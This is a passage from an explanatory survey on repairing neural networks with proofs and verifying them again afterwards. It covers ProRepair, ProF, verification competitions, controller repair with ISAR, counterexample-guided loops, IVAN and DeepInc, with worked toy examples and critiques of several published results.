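ProRepair repaired all 36 ACAS Xu networks that broke the same property, each in 21 seconds or less, while APRNN repaired eight. These proofs cover the property's full five-dimensional region, unlike those for the ten slices. But the networks' training and test data aren't public, and Ma and colleagues don't report how much correct behaviour the repairs destroyed. On a small CIFAR-10 classifier, ProRepair succeeded in all 50 attempts when 20 inputs could vary and in 41 of 50 when 160 could. On a digit classifier, it succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts when all 784 pixels could vary, each by at most 0.001.

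### Guaranteed equal treatment

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* applies the same combination of training and proof to networks that make yes/no decisions about people. Its method, ProF, guarantees that each person in the repair set gets the same decision as anyone whose other attributes are the same or nearly the same, whatever their protected attributes.

ProF first calculates the range of each feature over a group of similar people and trains the early layers to narrow these ranges. To preserve accuracy, it also trains on a small sample of the original data. It then solves for new weights in the last layer, using a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers.

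When ProF repairs the last layer, it describes each feature by formulas in the inputs, which gives tighter limits than separate ranges and so a smaller change. In the paper's example, the protected input x₁ runs from 0 to 8, another input x₂ runs from −1 to 1, and the output is 1 − 0.1 · (ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂)). Each ReLU can reach 14, so treating them separately gives a lowest possible output of −1.8. But they cannot both reach 14 at once, because the first does so only when x₂ = 1 and the second only when x₂ = −1. The actual lowest output is −0.6. A repair that raised the constant to make every decision positive would add 1.8 if it used the separate ranges, when 0.6 is enough.

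Across four datasets, ProF reduced unfairness by an average of 95.93% on the full data and 93.16% over the whole input space, compared with 71.44% and 72.67% for the best rival. These reductions were measured, while the proof covers only people similar to someone in the repair set. It guarantees that similar people among them get the same decision, but not that the decision is correct.

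## Why a repaired network must be verified again

The guarantees in the previous section cover the inputs that a repair was meant to fix. Other properties of the network may have been proved before the repair, for example that a collision-avoidance network never advises a turn towards an aircraft on the left. Those proofs apply to the old weights, so each property must be verified again after a repair, which can take far longer than the repair.

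### What a verifier proves

A property requires every input in a given region to produce an output in a given set. Testing individual inputs can't prove that a network satisfies the property, because infinitely many inputs always remain untested. A verifier instead calculates limits on the output that hold for the whole region.

Before its repair, the small classifier from earlier sections has weights w = (1, 0), so its score is the first coordinate. In the region where the first coordinate is between 0.3 and 1 and the second is between −1 and 0.7, every score is at least 0.3, which proves that the classifier assigns the whole region to class A. To find the lowest value of any other linear score in such a box, we choose, for each coordinate, the end of its range that makes its term smallest.

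ReLUs make the limits less exact. When x is between 0.5 and 1.5, the toy network f(x) = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) gives outputs between −1 and −0.5, but bounding its two units separately gives limits of −1.5 and 0. These limits prove that the output stays above −2, but not that it stays above −1.2, although it does. Splitting the range at x = 1, where the second unit switches on, makes the limits exact, because the network computes −x below 1 and always gives −1 above it.

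A verifier is sound if it never claims to have proved a false property. A complete verifier keeps splitting the problem until it finds a proof or a counterexample, while an incomplete one may stop without an answer. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) notes that incomplete verifiers can handle larger networks.

### Why proofs take so long

Every ReLU is either on or off, so a network with 300 ReLUs, like those used in the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system, has 2³⁰⁰ conceivable on/off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers rule out most of these patterns in large groups, but no known method does this quickly for every network. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) explains that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network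 on it, but finding one, or showing that none exists, is as hard as a large family of problems with no known fast general method.

One of these problems is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of test problems that turns such formulas into networks. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs, c + 2v hidden units and two outputs. Here is one way to build a network of that size:

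1. Let each variable x range from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1). This is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, so the sum over all variables is zero only if each of them is exactly true or false.
2. For a clause such as "A or not B or C", add the unit ReLU(B − A − C). With true and false values, it gives 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.
3. Subtract the sum of the clause units from 1. The result is 1 only if every clause is true.

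A verifier that decides whether the first sum can reach 0 while the last result is 1 also decides whether the formula has a solution. Many networks trained on real data are easier to verify than this worst case because they aren't built from logic puzzles.

### The scale of current verification

The competition's organizers ran 13 verification tools on 3,618 problems in 2026, with an average time limit of about two and a half minutes. Most of the tools used a single GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. The table shows some of the networks.

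| Network | Weights | Inputs that can vary | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s |
| Lattice networks (largest) | 67 million | 2 | 10 min on average |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 20 min on average |

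These are the sizes of the problems that researchers consider worth attempting, but the tools may not be able to solve them reliably. The number of weights is also a poor guide to difficulty, because some of the VGG-16 problems change only one pixel and the largest lattice networks have only two inputs.

The transformers are tiny by current standards, with two or three layers, and their designers replaced one of the usual components to make verification easier. They classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the property allows each pixel to change by at most 1/255 of its range. The sentence classifiers are even further from a language model. Sentence-BERT, a separate model that the proof doesn't cover, produces the representation of each sentence, and the verified network only sorts a 30-number version of it into two classes.

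Even the best tools can run out of time on networks trained to be easy to verify. α,β-CROWN, which won the competition, had up to 1,000 seconds to check each of 60,000 properties of six such image classifiers. Ladner and colleagues report that it ran out of time on 2,994 properties, or 5%, which took about 35 days of computing. For one network, the figure was 14%. A developer who fine-tuned that network would have to run all 10,000 of its checks again.

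Verifiers can also contain bugs. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, and two of its benchmarks exist mainly to catch false proofs. These tests are even more important because an AI coding assistant did most of the work on vibecheck, the second-place tool, over two months. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In 2026, a counterexample could overturn another tool's proof only if it broke the property, with no tolerance allowed, when the organizers ran the network in a fixed software environment.

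### How a repair invalidates a proof

The proof about the small classifier depends on its weights, and repairing the buggy input b = (0.5, 1) changes them to (0.76, −0.48). The lowest score in the region is now 0.76 × 0.3 − 0.48 × 0.7 = −0.108, at the corner (0.3, 0.7), so the property is false. It fails even though b lies outside the region and the old training inputs inside it, p and r, are still classified correctly.

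A test could easily miss the damage, because the wrong answers fill a triangle that covers only 1.3% of the region. If we tested 100 random inputs from the region, there would be a 26% chance that all of them passed.

Earlier sections described other repairs of b, which also use a bias. The table shows what each of them does to the region.

| Repair of b | Old inputs still right | Lowest score in the region | Where |
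|---|---|---|---|
| None | p, q, r | 0.30 | Along the edge where the first coordinate is 0.3 |
| One gradient step | p, r | −0.108 | (0.3, 0.7) |
| Projection against p and q | p, q, r | −0.177 | (1, 0.7) |
| Weights (0.1, −1), bias 0.9 | p, q, r | 0.23 | (0.3, 0.7) |
| Weights (1, −2), bias 1.49 | p, q, r | 0.39 | (0.3, 0.7) |

Projection damages the property most, although it was meant to protect p and q. The last two repairs keep the property, and one of them increases its margin. All three repairs with a bias get every known input right, so we can tell them apart only by checking the region again.

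The same problem arises after any fine-tuning. Ugare and colleagues contrast networks with software, where a change often affects a small part of a large program and developers can reuse proofs about the rest. Most updates to a network change weights throughout one or more layers. They write that developers still relied mainly on test accuracy because existing complete verifiers had to start again after even a slight change.

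### Protecting regions that have been verified

Repairing a network that controls a machine can undo much of its verified behaviour, because the controller's output affects its next input and a small change can grow over many steps. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) defines a task called Repair with Preservation. The goal is a single new network that fixes as many failing regions as possible, but every region verified before the repair must still be verifiable afterwards.

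They tested it on two simulated tasks. An underwater vehicle has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from the lower edge of a pipe for 30 seconds, and a car in a valley has to back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb the other. They divided the possible starting conditions into 2,000 small regions for the vehicle and 900 for the car. Their verifier, Verisig, is sound but incomplete, so the regions fall into three groups:

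| Before repair | Vehicle | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 141 | 366 |
| Not verified, but no failure in 100 simulated runs | 963 | 11 |
| At least one failure in 100 runs | 896 | 523 |

Their algorithm, Incremental Simulated Annealing Repair (ISAR), protects the first group and tries to repair the third. It measures each run by a robustness score, which is positive if the run succeeds and grows with the margin of success. For the vehicle, it is the smallest distance to either limit during the run. ISAR then works as follows:

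1. Choose the failing region with the highest average robustness, since it should be the easiest to repair.
2. Add a little random noise to all the network's weights.
3. Rate the new network by its average robustness on the failing starts, plus the average logarithm of its robustness on the protected ones. The logarithm falls steeply near zero, so it penalizes changes that bring a protected start close to failure.
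4. Keep the new network if its rating is higher, and sometimes even if it is lower, which helps the search escape dead ends. But reject it if any protected start now fails.
5. After up to 100 such attempts, add any newly repaired regions to the protected group, and move on to the next failing region.
6. When the search ends, run the verifier on every region again.

Lu and colleagues' printed formula for the fourth step has a sign error. It gives the probability of keeping a worse network as exp(−Δ/τ), where Δ is the change in rating and τ is a temperature that falls during the search. Δ is negative for a worse network, so this value is more than 1, and the search would keep every worse network that passed the safety check. The usual rule is exp(Δ/τ).

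The table compares ISAR with a version that has no protection and one that replaces the random changes with gradient steps.

| Method | Vehicle: verified regions lost | Vehicle: failing regions repaired | Car: verified regions lost | Car: failing regions repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISAR | 0 of 141 | 730 of 896 | 0 of 366 | 123 of 523 |
| Without protection | 9 of 141 | 730 of 896 | 29 of 366 | 189 of 523 |
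| Gradient steps with protection | 0 of 141 | 0 of 896 | 0 of 366 | 0 of 523 |

Protection did not reduce the number of repairs for the vehicle, but it reduced the number for the car by about a third. Gradient steps repaired nothing because, at each of the three step sizes tried, every step made at least one protected start fail. This is discouraging for fine-tuning, but Lu and colleagues used plain gradient steps. The projection methods described earlier might have found a less damaging direction.

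A region counts as repaired if it has no failures in 100 simulated runs, which is much weaker than a proof. For the vehicle, the number of verified regions rose from 141 to 173, so at most 32 of the 730 repaired regions have a proof. The number rose more for the car, from 366 to 469. Some of the unproved regions may be entirely safe, because Verisig's bounds are loose.

ISAR doesn't protect regions that it couldn't verify before the repair, even if they showed no failures. For the car, 400 of the original failing regions remained unrepaired, but 410 regions failed after the repair. Every verified region stayed verified, so the other ten must come from the 11 unverified regions that had passed all their simulated runs.

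The algorithm doesn't guarantee that the proofs will still hold after the repair. During the search, it checks only the simulated starts because running the verifier takes too long. If a protected region fails the final verification, Lu and colleagues suggest using more starts or a stronger penalty, but none failed in their tests.

### What other repairs did to the same controllers

*Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2025) later compared several existing repair methods on the same tasks. One used reinforcement learning, which improves a controller by trial and error. It repaired 23.9% of the car's failing regions, about as many as ISAR, but lost 89.1% of the verified ones.

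Two other methods trained the network to imitate successful runs produced by a planning program. Neither lost any of the vehicle's verified regions, but on the car each lost about 90% of the verified regions and repaired less than 7% of the failing ones, even though one is designed to keep the change in weights small. This test was hard for imitation, though, because the planner had succeeded from only two of 8,173 failing starts, and both methods had to learn from those two runs.

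A shield does not change the network, but replaces its action whenever a separate calculation predicts a failure. The proof about the network is still valid, but it does not cover the whole system, because the shield can override a correct action. In the comparison, errors in that calculation turned 4.9% of the vehicle's successful starts into failures and caused wrong interventions on 41.8% of the car's successful starts.

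Verification took most of the computing time. ISAR repaired the vehicle's controller in 26 minutes and the car's in six, but Verisig took an average of 360 seconds to verify each vehicle region and 1,975 seconds for each car region. One pass over all the regions takes about 200 hours of processor time for the vehicle and 494 for the car, and ISAR needs a pass both before and after the repair. Developers can shorten the wait by verifying many regions in parallel. Verification is slow even though these controllers have only about 1,200 and 340 weights, because each proof must cover dozens of control steps.

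### Verifying, fine-tuning and verifying again

When the new check fails, a complete verifier returns a counterexample, which can go into the repair set. Counterexample-guided repair turns this into a loop:

1. Run the verifier, and stop if it proves the property.
2. Otherwise, add the counterexample to the repair set.
3. Fine-tune until the network gets the whole repair set right, then return to the first step.

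SpecRepair, which Bauer-Marquart and colleagues published in 2022, searches for counterexamples, resumes training with a penalty on them, and then runs a verifier on the result. Lu and colleagues class it among methods that assume a finite number of counterexamples.

The repair set has to keep the earlier inputs, because fixing only the newest counterexample can undo the previous repair. In the small classifier without a bias, the first repair lowers the score of b to −0.1, and the verifier then returns the counterexample (0.3, 0.7), which has a score of −0.108. Taking gradient steps on that input alone until its score reaches zero raises the score of b to 0.058, so b is misclassified again.

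Training on both inputs together gets further. The weights (−1, 0.46) give b a score of −0.04 and (0.3, 0.7) a score of 0.022, so both are right. But the verifier now returns the corner (1, −1), where the score is −1.46. With this third input the loop reaches a dead end, because

b = 1.5 × (0.3, 0.7) + 0.05 × (1, −1)

so b can't have a negative score unless at least one of the two corners does too. No classifier without a bias can satisfy the property and get b right.

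With a bias, the loop succeeds after one counterexample. The weights (0.662, −0.474) and a bias of 0.134 correct b and give (0.3, 0.7) a score just above zero. That corner now has the lowest score in the region, so the property holds throughout the region. But the old input q scores −0.028 and is misclassified. The loop doesn't check q, which lies outside the region, or train on it, because it isn't in the repair set.

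For a linear classifier and a box of inputs, the loop provably ends if the verifier always returns the input that violates the property most. That input can always be a corner of the box, and a two-dimensional box has four corners. If each round of training gets the whole repair set right, no corner can be a counterexample twice, so the loop ends after at most four counterexamples. If training can't get the repair set right, the loop ends without a repair.

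A verifier that returns the first counterexample it finds can keep the loop going forever. Suppose the score is x + c, x lies between 0 and 1, every score has to be zero or more, and c starts at −0.8. The verifier returns x = 0.4, and training raises c to −0.4, just enough to correct that input. The verifier then returns 0.2, then 0.1, and so on. Each repair corrects the input the verifier returned, but some inputs nearer zero are still wrong. Returning the worst input, x = 0, would have ended the loop after one repair. Requiring a margin of at least 0.4 at the first counterexample would have done the same, and any fixed margin above zero ends the loop eventually in this example.

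The first argument relies on a fixed list of corners, which neural networks lack. In a ReLU network, the worst input lies at a corner of one of the linear regions, but fine-tuning moves those regions, so each round can create new corners. In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) prove that the loop terminates for some simpler models and can fail to terminate in a general setting, but they leave the question open for neural networks. In their experiments, common verifiers worked well for repair despite the unfavourable theory. Because the loop may not terminate, a developer using it needs a limit on the number of rounds and a plan for what to do if the limit is reached.

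*Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes BIRDNN, which avoids the repeated proofs by sampling inputs from the regions where the network breaks a property. One version gives each failing sample the output of a nearby correct one and retrains the network on these targets. Another finds units that behave differently on failing and correct samples and searches for better values for them.

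Liang and colleagues calculate the probability that the repaired network satisfies the property as

q(1 − v) + (1 − q)u

where q is the share of samples that were right before the repair, v is the share of those that the repair breaks, and u is the share of failing samples that it fixes. If q = 0.9, v = 0.02 and u = 0.95, the result is 97.7%. But this is the probability that the output is acceptable for one randomly chosen input. The property concerns every input in the region, and with 2.3% of them still wrong, it is false. The figure may be good enough when failures are tolerable and inputs arrive at random, but it can't replace a proof that someone is relying on.

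### Updated models in medical devices

Regulators also have to decide when a changed model needs a new assessment. In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. The FDA finalized its guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, in December 2024. Under this guidance, a plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can release changes that follow it without submitting the device for review again, but it must still run the tests in the plan. Fine-tuning on new failures could qualify if the plan covers it and the repaired model meets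 the plan's acceptance criteria. The guidance relies on performance testing and doesn't require a mathematical proof, so a repaired model could pass even if it no longer has a property that someone had proved about the previous version.

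## Reusing the old proof to verify the repaired network

A repaired network needs a new proof, but the verifier may not have to repeat all the work behind the old one. Much of that work goes into dividing a hard problem into easy pieces, and the same division often still works after a small change in the weights. The verifier usually has to recalculate the limits on the outputs, because they were calculated from the old weights.

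### Branch and bound

Most complete verifiers use a procedure called branch and bound. It applies to any property of the form C · y ≥ 0, where y is the list of outputs and C is a list of coefficients. For "fox squirrel scores at least as high as sea lion", C has a 1 for fox squirrel, a −1 for sea lion and zeros elsewhere. The verifier works as follows:

1. Calculate a lower limit, LB, on C · y over the whole region. If LB is zero or more, the property holds.
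2. If LB is negative, look at the values that produced it. If a real input produces them, that input is a counterexample and the search ends. Often no input does, because the limits are loose enough to allow impossible combinations of values.
3. In that case, choose a ReLU that some inputs in the region may switch on and others off. Split the problem into one half where the ReLU is on and one where it is off. In each half the ReLU is a linear function, so the limits become tighter.
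4. Repeat for each half until the verifier has proved every piece or found a counterexample.

The pieces form a tree, with the original problem at the root and the pieces that needed no further splitting as the leaves. Splitting on every ReLU would make the limits exact but take far too long, so verifiers use a scoring rule to estimate which split will help most. Some verifiers split the range of an input instead, which works for the five inputs of ACAS Xu but not for images with thousands of pixels.

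For the toy network f(x) = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1), one split on the second ReLU is enough to prove that the output stays above −1.2 when x is between 0.5 and 1.5. The proof tree has three nodes, one for the original problem and one for each of its two halves.

### Starting from the old tree

IVAN, Ugare and colleagues' tool, saves this tree and uses it to verify the updated network. Each ReLU is either on or off, so the leaves together cover every input in the region, whatever the weights are, and proving the property for every leaf proves it for the whole region. IVAN recalculates the limits with the new weights, so a badly chosen tree slows verification but can't lead to a false proof.

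In the paper's example, a network has four ReLUs and two inputs between 0 and 1, and its output must be at least −14. The verifier's first lower bound on the output plus 14 is −7. Because this is negative, it doesn't prove the requirement, so the verifier starts splitting the problem into cases. The finished proof is a tree of nine nodes, made up of four that were split and five leaves that were proved. For an updated network with slightly different weights, the ordinary procedure builds the same tree and again takes nine bounding steps. Starting from the five old leaves takes only five steps.

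A tree with n leaves has 2n − 1 nodes, so this kind of reuse can avoid almost half of the bounding steps but no more. To save more, IVAN also removes splits that helped little. It scores each split by

min(LB of first half − LB before, LB of second half − LB before)

The score is the smaller of the two improvements because the verifier has to prove both halves. If a limit of −7 became −6.9 in one half and −2 in the other, the score would be 0.1.

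When a split's score is below a threshold θ, IVAN deletes the split and everything under one of its halves, keeping the half whose limit changed less. That half is nearly the same problem as before the split, so the later splits that worked there should also work on the undivided problem. In the example, IVAN deletes the first split and a half with two leaves. The three remaining leaves all pass on the updated network.

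| Method | Bounding steps | New splits |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 9 | 4 |
| Start from all the old leaves | 5 | 0 |
| Start again, but choose splits in a better order | 5 | 2 |
| IVAN | 3 | 0 |

If a leaf fails, IVAN splits it further. It chooses which ReLU to split using a weighted average of the verifier's usual score and how much splitting that ReLU improved the limits last time.

### How much the last layer can change

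For updates that change only the weights of the last layer, Ugare and colleagues prove that the old tree settles the property if

‖E‖ ≤ |LB| / (‖C‖ · η)

Here E is the matrix of weight changes, and ‖E‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. LB is the lower limit on C · y from the old tree, and ‖C‖ is the Euclidean length of the vector C. η is the greatest Euclidean length that the vector entering the last layer can have within the verifier's limits. The weight changes move C · y by at most ‖C‖ · ‖E‖ · η. If LB was zero or more and this amount is no more than |LB|, C · y still can't fall below zero.

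The small classifier from earlier sections has one layer, so the values entering its last layer are the inputs themselves. The theorem's network has a ReLU after its last layer, which we can ignore here. The old proof covered first coordinates from 0.3 to 1 and second coordinates from −1 to 0.7. The lowest score in that region was 0.3, C is 1, and the longest input is (1, −1), with length 1.414. The allowed change is 0.3/1.414 = 0.212. The one-step repair of the buggy input b changed the weights by 0.537, which is more than the allowed change. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the property still holds, and the repair did make it false.

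The limit is conservative because it combines the lowest score with the longest input, which occur at different points. The property actually holds for any change smaller than 0.287, but repairing b without a bias takes a change of at least 0.447.

The same difficulty affects last-layer repairs in general. The more confidently the network was wrong about an input, the more the weights have to change, but the theorem covers only changes too small to overcome the property's margin. For comparisons between two categories, a repair can stay within this limit only if the error was smaller than the margin, after dividing each by the length of the corresponding input vector to the last layer.

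Checking the size of a change normally requires the weights from before and after it, which a supplier may want to keep secret. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) proposes cryptographic proofs that don't reveal the weights but show that an update stays within a limit on its size, its rank or the number of weights it changes. To check size, the method gives each weight change a random sign, adds them up and requires the total to stay below a threshold, then repeats this with new signs.

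In principle, such a proof could be combined with the theorem above, but the size check as printed is weaker than claimed. With a size limit of 1 and a 1% chance of error, the method runs the check 19 times and supposedly guarantees a size of at most 1.34. But an update that changes a single weight by 4 always passes, because its total is 4 or −4 in every check and the threshold is 4.06.

### Speedups and slowdowns

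Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on five image classifiers with between 512 and 9,508 units. They updated the networks by quantization, which stores each weight with less precision, and separately by randomly changing every weight by up to a set percentage. The table shows how many times faster IVAN was than the same verifier starting from scratch, so values below 1 are slowdowns.

| Network | 16-bit weights | 8-bit weights | 2% random change | 5% random change | 10% random change |
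|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, wider | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, deeper | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

The reported geometric mean speedups are 2.4 times for the quantized image classifiers and 3.8 times for the ACAS Xu networks. The ten quantization results in the table have a geometric mean of 2.2, so the published 2.4 was probably calculated differently.

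IVAN's largest speedup was 43 times, on a property where it cut the tree from 345 nodes to 28 and the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. In the same test, 83 of the 100 properties gained less than 20%, but these were easy and took IVAN only 16 seconds altogether, so they hardly affect the total. On properties that took the ordinary verifier more than ten seconds, the average speedup was 3.1 times. Across all the quantized image classifiers, IVAN also settled 13 properties that the ordinary verifier couldn't finish in time, and it never ran out of time on a property that the ordinary verifier proved.

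With random changes of 10%, IVAN was slower than starting from scratch on four of the five networks, and took about 75% longer in the worst case. Ugare and colleagues explain that the old splits no longer suit the new network. This can happen with an earlier repaired version of the toy network, −ReLU(1.6x) + ReLU(2.2x − 1.1), whose second ReLU is never off when x is between 0.5 and 1.5. The output is then 0.6x − 1.1, and a verifier starting from scratch can prove in one step that it stays above −1.2. Starting from the old tree takes two steps, because the verifier also has to check the half where the second ReLU was off.

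None of these tests used a repaired network. A repair has to change at least some answers, whereas quantization is meant to leave them unchanged and random changes aren't directed at any particular output. Ugare and colleagues argue that even the 2% random changes alter a network more than fine-tuning usually does. But fine-tuning tends to move weights in directions that strongly affect the outputs, so a smaller change might disturb the tree just as much. The results for quantized networks are encouraging, but we can't use them to predict the speedup after a repair.

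IVAN also requires the old and new networks to have the same architecture, so it doesn't directly apply to decoupled networks or to REASSURE's patches. And it has less to reuse for the property that the repair was meant to fix, because the old search for that property ended at a counterexample, perhaps before the verifier had divided the rest of the region finely enough.

### Checking old contradictions

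Incremental constraint solving reuses the reasons why parts of the old search failed to find a counterexample. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Chi and colleagues, 2023) introduces DeepInc, a tool built on the verifier Marabou. Marabou writes the network and the negation of the property as equations and inequalities. A solution is a counterexample, and if no branch of the search has a solution, the property holds.

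Their example network has two inputs between −1 and 1 and computes

y = 0.4 · ReLU(0.2x₁ − 0.7x₂ − 0.1) + 0.6 · ReLU(0.8x₁ − 0.8x₂)

The property is y < 0.3, so the solver looks for an input with y ≥ 0.3. One such input is (1, −1), where y is 1.28, but the solver can still close the branch where the second ReLU is off. Over the whole input region, the first ReLU can reach 0.8, which limits y to 0.32 in this branch and is not enough to close it. However, the second ReLU is off only when x₁ ≤ x₂, and with this condition linear programming lowers the first ReLU's limit to 0.4. Then y is at most 0.16, so no input in this branch has y ≥ 0.3.

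Suppose fine-tuning changes the weight from 0.4 to 0.5. The highest possible y in this branch becomes 0.2, so the old contradiction still holds and one check closes the branch again. If the weight becomes 0.8 instead, y can reach 0.32 and the contradiction disappears. The solver then has to search the branch, which now contains a counterexample at (−1, −1).

DeepInc makes such checks systematically. For each branch that the old search closed, it retrieves the ReLU settings and the equation that led to the contradiction. It recomputes the equation with the new weights, tightens the limits by linear programming, and checks whether the contradiction still holds. Where the old search found a counterexample, DeepInc looks for a new one in the same branch and nearby ones. Solvers for ordinary logic problems can reuse old conclusions more directly, because an update usually leaves most constraints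 unchanged.

Yang and colleagues report that DeepInc was usually faster than solving from scratch, sometimes by several orders of magnitude when the property held both before and after the change. In the cases where it was slower, they found that a small weight change had altered the network's behaviour enough to make the problem harder.

They also used DeepInc in a repair method that limits how fast the weights change during training, to preserve the network's other properties. DeepInc checks whether the repair has fixed the violated property. The repaired networks kept more of their other properties than networks repaired by competing methods, especially the property that small changes to an input don't change its label. This experiment is more relevant to repair than IVAN's tests on quantized networks, although the limit on weight changes may have done more than the solver to preserve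 those properties.

### Bounding the difference between two networks

Differential verification calculates how far the outputs of two networks can differ on any input in a region. Ugare and colleagues describe ReluDiff, a 2020 tool that does this by splitting the input region, and a later version called NeuroDiff that handles larger networks. If the old network satisfies a property by some margin, and the repaired network's outputs can't fall below the old ones by more than that margin, the repaired network satisfies the property too.

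Analysing the old and repaired networks together gives tighter limits on the change in score than analysing each one separately. In the region covered by the small classifier's old proof, the old scores run from 0.3 to 1, and the scores after the one-step repair run from −0.108 to 1.24. Based on these ranges alone, the score at some input could have fallen by up to 1.108. But the change at any input is −0.24x₁ − 0.48x₂, so the score falls by at most 0.576 in this region.

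The table shows this calculation for three repairs of b. For the repairs with a bias, the bias counts as a weight on an extra input that is always 1, which lowers the theorem's limit from 0.212 to 0.173. The proved lowest score is the old lowest score, 0.3, plus the lowest change in the score.

| Repair of b | Weight change | Theorem's limit | Lowest change in score | Proved lowest score | Actual lowest score |
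|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 0.54 | 0.212 | −0.576 | −0.276 | −0.108 |
| Weights (0.1, −1), bias 0.9 | 1.62 | 0.173 | −0.70 | −0.40 | 0.23 |
| Weights (1, −2), bias 1.49 | 2.49 | 0.173 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The last repair moves the weights farthest, about 14 times the theorem's limit, but differential verification proves that it preserves the property. Every score in the region rises, which can't be determined from the size of the weight change. For the second repair, the calculation can't prove the property, even though it holds, because the score falls most at (1, 0.7), where the old score was 1 and could fall a long way without violating the property. A linear classifier is easier to check directly. In a deep network, the bounds on the difference are estimates, so more true properties may go unproved.

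Even where nobody has proved a property, a developer could use differential verification to show that a repair hardly changes the outputs anywhere in a region that matters. The region has to exclude the buggy inputs, since the repair is supposed to change their outputs.

### Templates inside the network

An incomplete verifier can reuse work at one of the network's inner layers. Suppose it has proved that a certain box of values at layer k, called a template, always leads to the right answer. To check another input region, the verifier calculates the range of values the region can produce at layer k. If that range lies inside the template, the proof is complete and the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

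In 2022, Ugare, Singh and Misailovic introduced proof transfer, which extends this idea from many input regions on one network to several approximate versions of a network. According to *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026), the method transforms the old templates to suit each new network and also works for convolutional networks. It has fewer uses than IVAN because it relies on incomplete verifiers and covers only certain properties, such as resistance to changes in a few pixels or in one patch of an image.

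A template at layer k is a statement about the layers after k. It therefore remains valid if the repair changes only earlier layers, as ProRepair does, though the verifier has to recalculate the values that reach it. If the repair changes a later layer, the verifier has to prove the template again. When only the last layer changes, the old limits on every earlier layer remain correct, and the verifier has to recalculate only the limits for the last layer. Full fine-tuning changes every layer, so the verifier has to prove the templates again and recalculate all the limits.

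### Many properties of one network

Two 2026 papers study how to reuse verification work across properties of a single network with fixed weights. Their methods could shorten the verification of a repaired network when a developer has many related properties to check, but they don't transfer the old network's proof to it.

Das and colleagues ask when templates save time. Their estimate of the speedup can be written as

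1 / (1 + h − ρ · (L − k)/L)

where L is the number of layers, ρ is the share of checks that end at a template in layer k, and h is the extra time for making and comparing templates, as a fraction of the ordinary verification time. Take a network with seven layers, a template at layer 2 and an overhead of 10%. If 80% of the checks end at the template, verification is 1.9 times as fast. If only 5% do, it is 6% slower.

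The share depends partly on whether different checks leave the same ReLUs undecided. A template covering many checks must allow for every ReLU that any of them leaves undecided. If these ReLUs differ between checks, the template becomes so loose that the verifier can't use it to prove the right answer. Early layers usually had this problem. Templates also tended to work less well on networks that hadn't been trained for provable robustness.

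Das and colleagues compared 48 combinations of dataset, network and verification method, with 750,000 checks in each. An older strategy with templates at fixed layers slowed verification in 19 of the combinations. Their tool, FastCert, first tries templates on 200 sample checks per image, then uses them only where they are likely to save time. On average it was 1.13 times as fast as the older strategy. Where templates didn't help, it reduced the average slowdown from 10.1% to 1.6%. Checks share templates only when they concern the same image, so a developer who rechecks a repaired network on thousands of images would need separate templates for each one.

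Elsaleh and colleagues reuse conflicts, which are combinations of ReLU settings that the verifier has shown can't produce a counterexample. If a combination can't produce a counterexample in a large region, it can't produce one in any smaller region inside it, so the verifier can skip it there. To find how far the pixels of a handwritten digit can change before the network's label does, a verifier checks regions of many sizes. Reusing conflicts from larger regions cut the average time for this search from 316 to 234 seconds.

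Conflicts aren't safe to reuse after the weights change. When x is between 0.5 and 0.9, the second ReLU of the original toy network is always off, so a verifier can record "second ReLU on" as impossible. In the repaired network, that ReLU is on for every x above 0.5. A verifier that kept the old conflict would skip almost the whole region and might report a false property as proved. IVAN avoids this because it reuses only how the problem was divided.

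Elsaleh and colleagues' largest speedup came from a loop of training and verification much like counterexample-guided repair. The loop trained a network to certify that a simulated spacecraft would dock safely. When the verifier couldn't settle a property within five seconds, it split the input region in half and passed the conflicts on to both halves. Reusing the conflicts cut the average time from 84 to 44 seconds for the 491 properties that needed splitting. The savings came from reuse within each verification, since every round of training changed the weights. A repair loop could in principle use IVAN to carry the tree from one round to the next, while the verifier learns and reuses new conflicts within each round.

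## Repairing language models by fine-tuning

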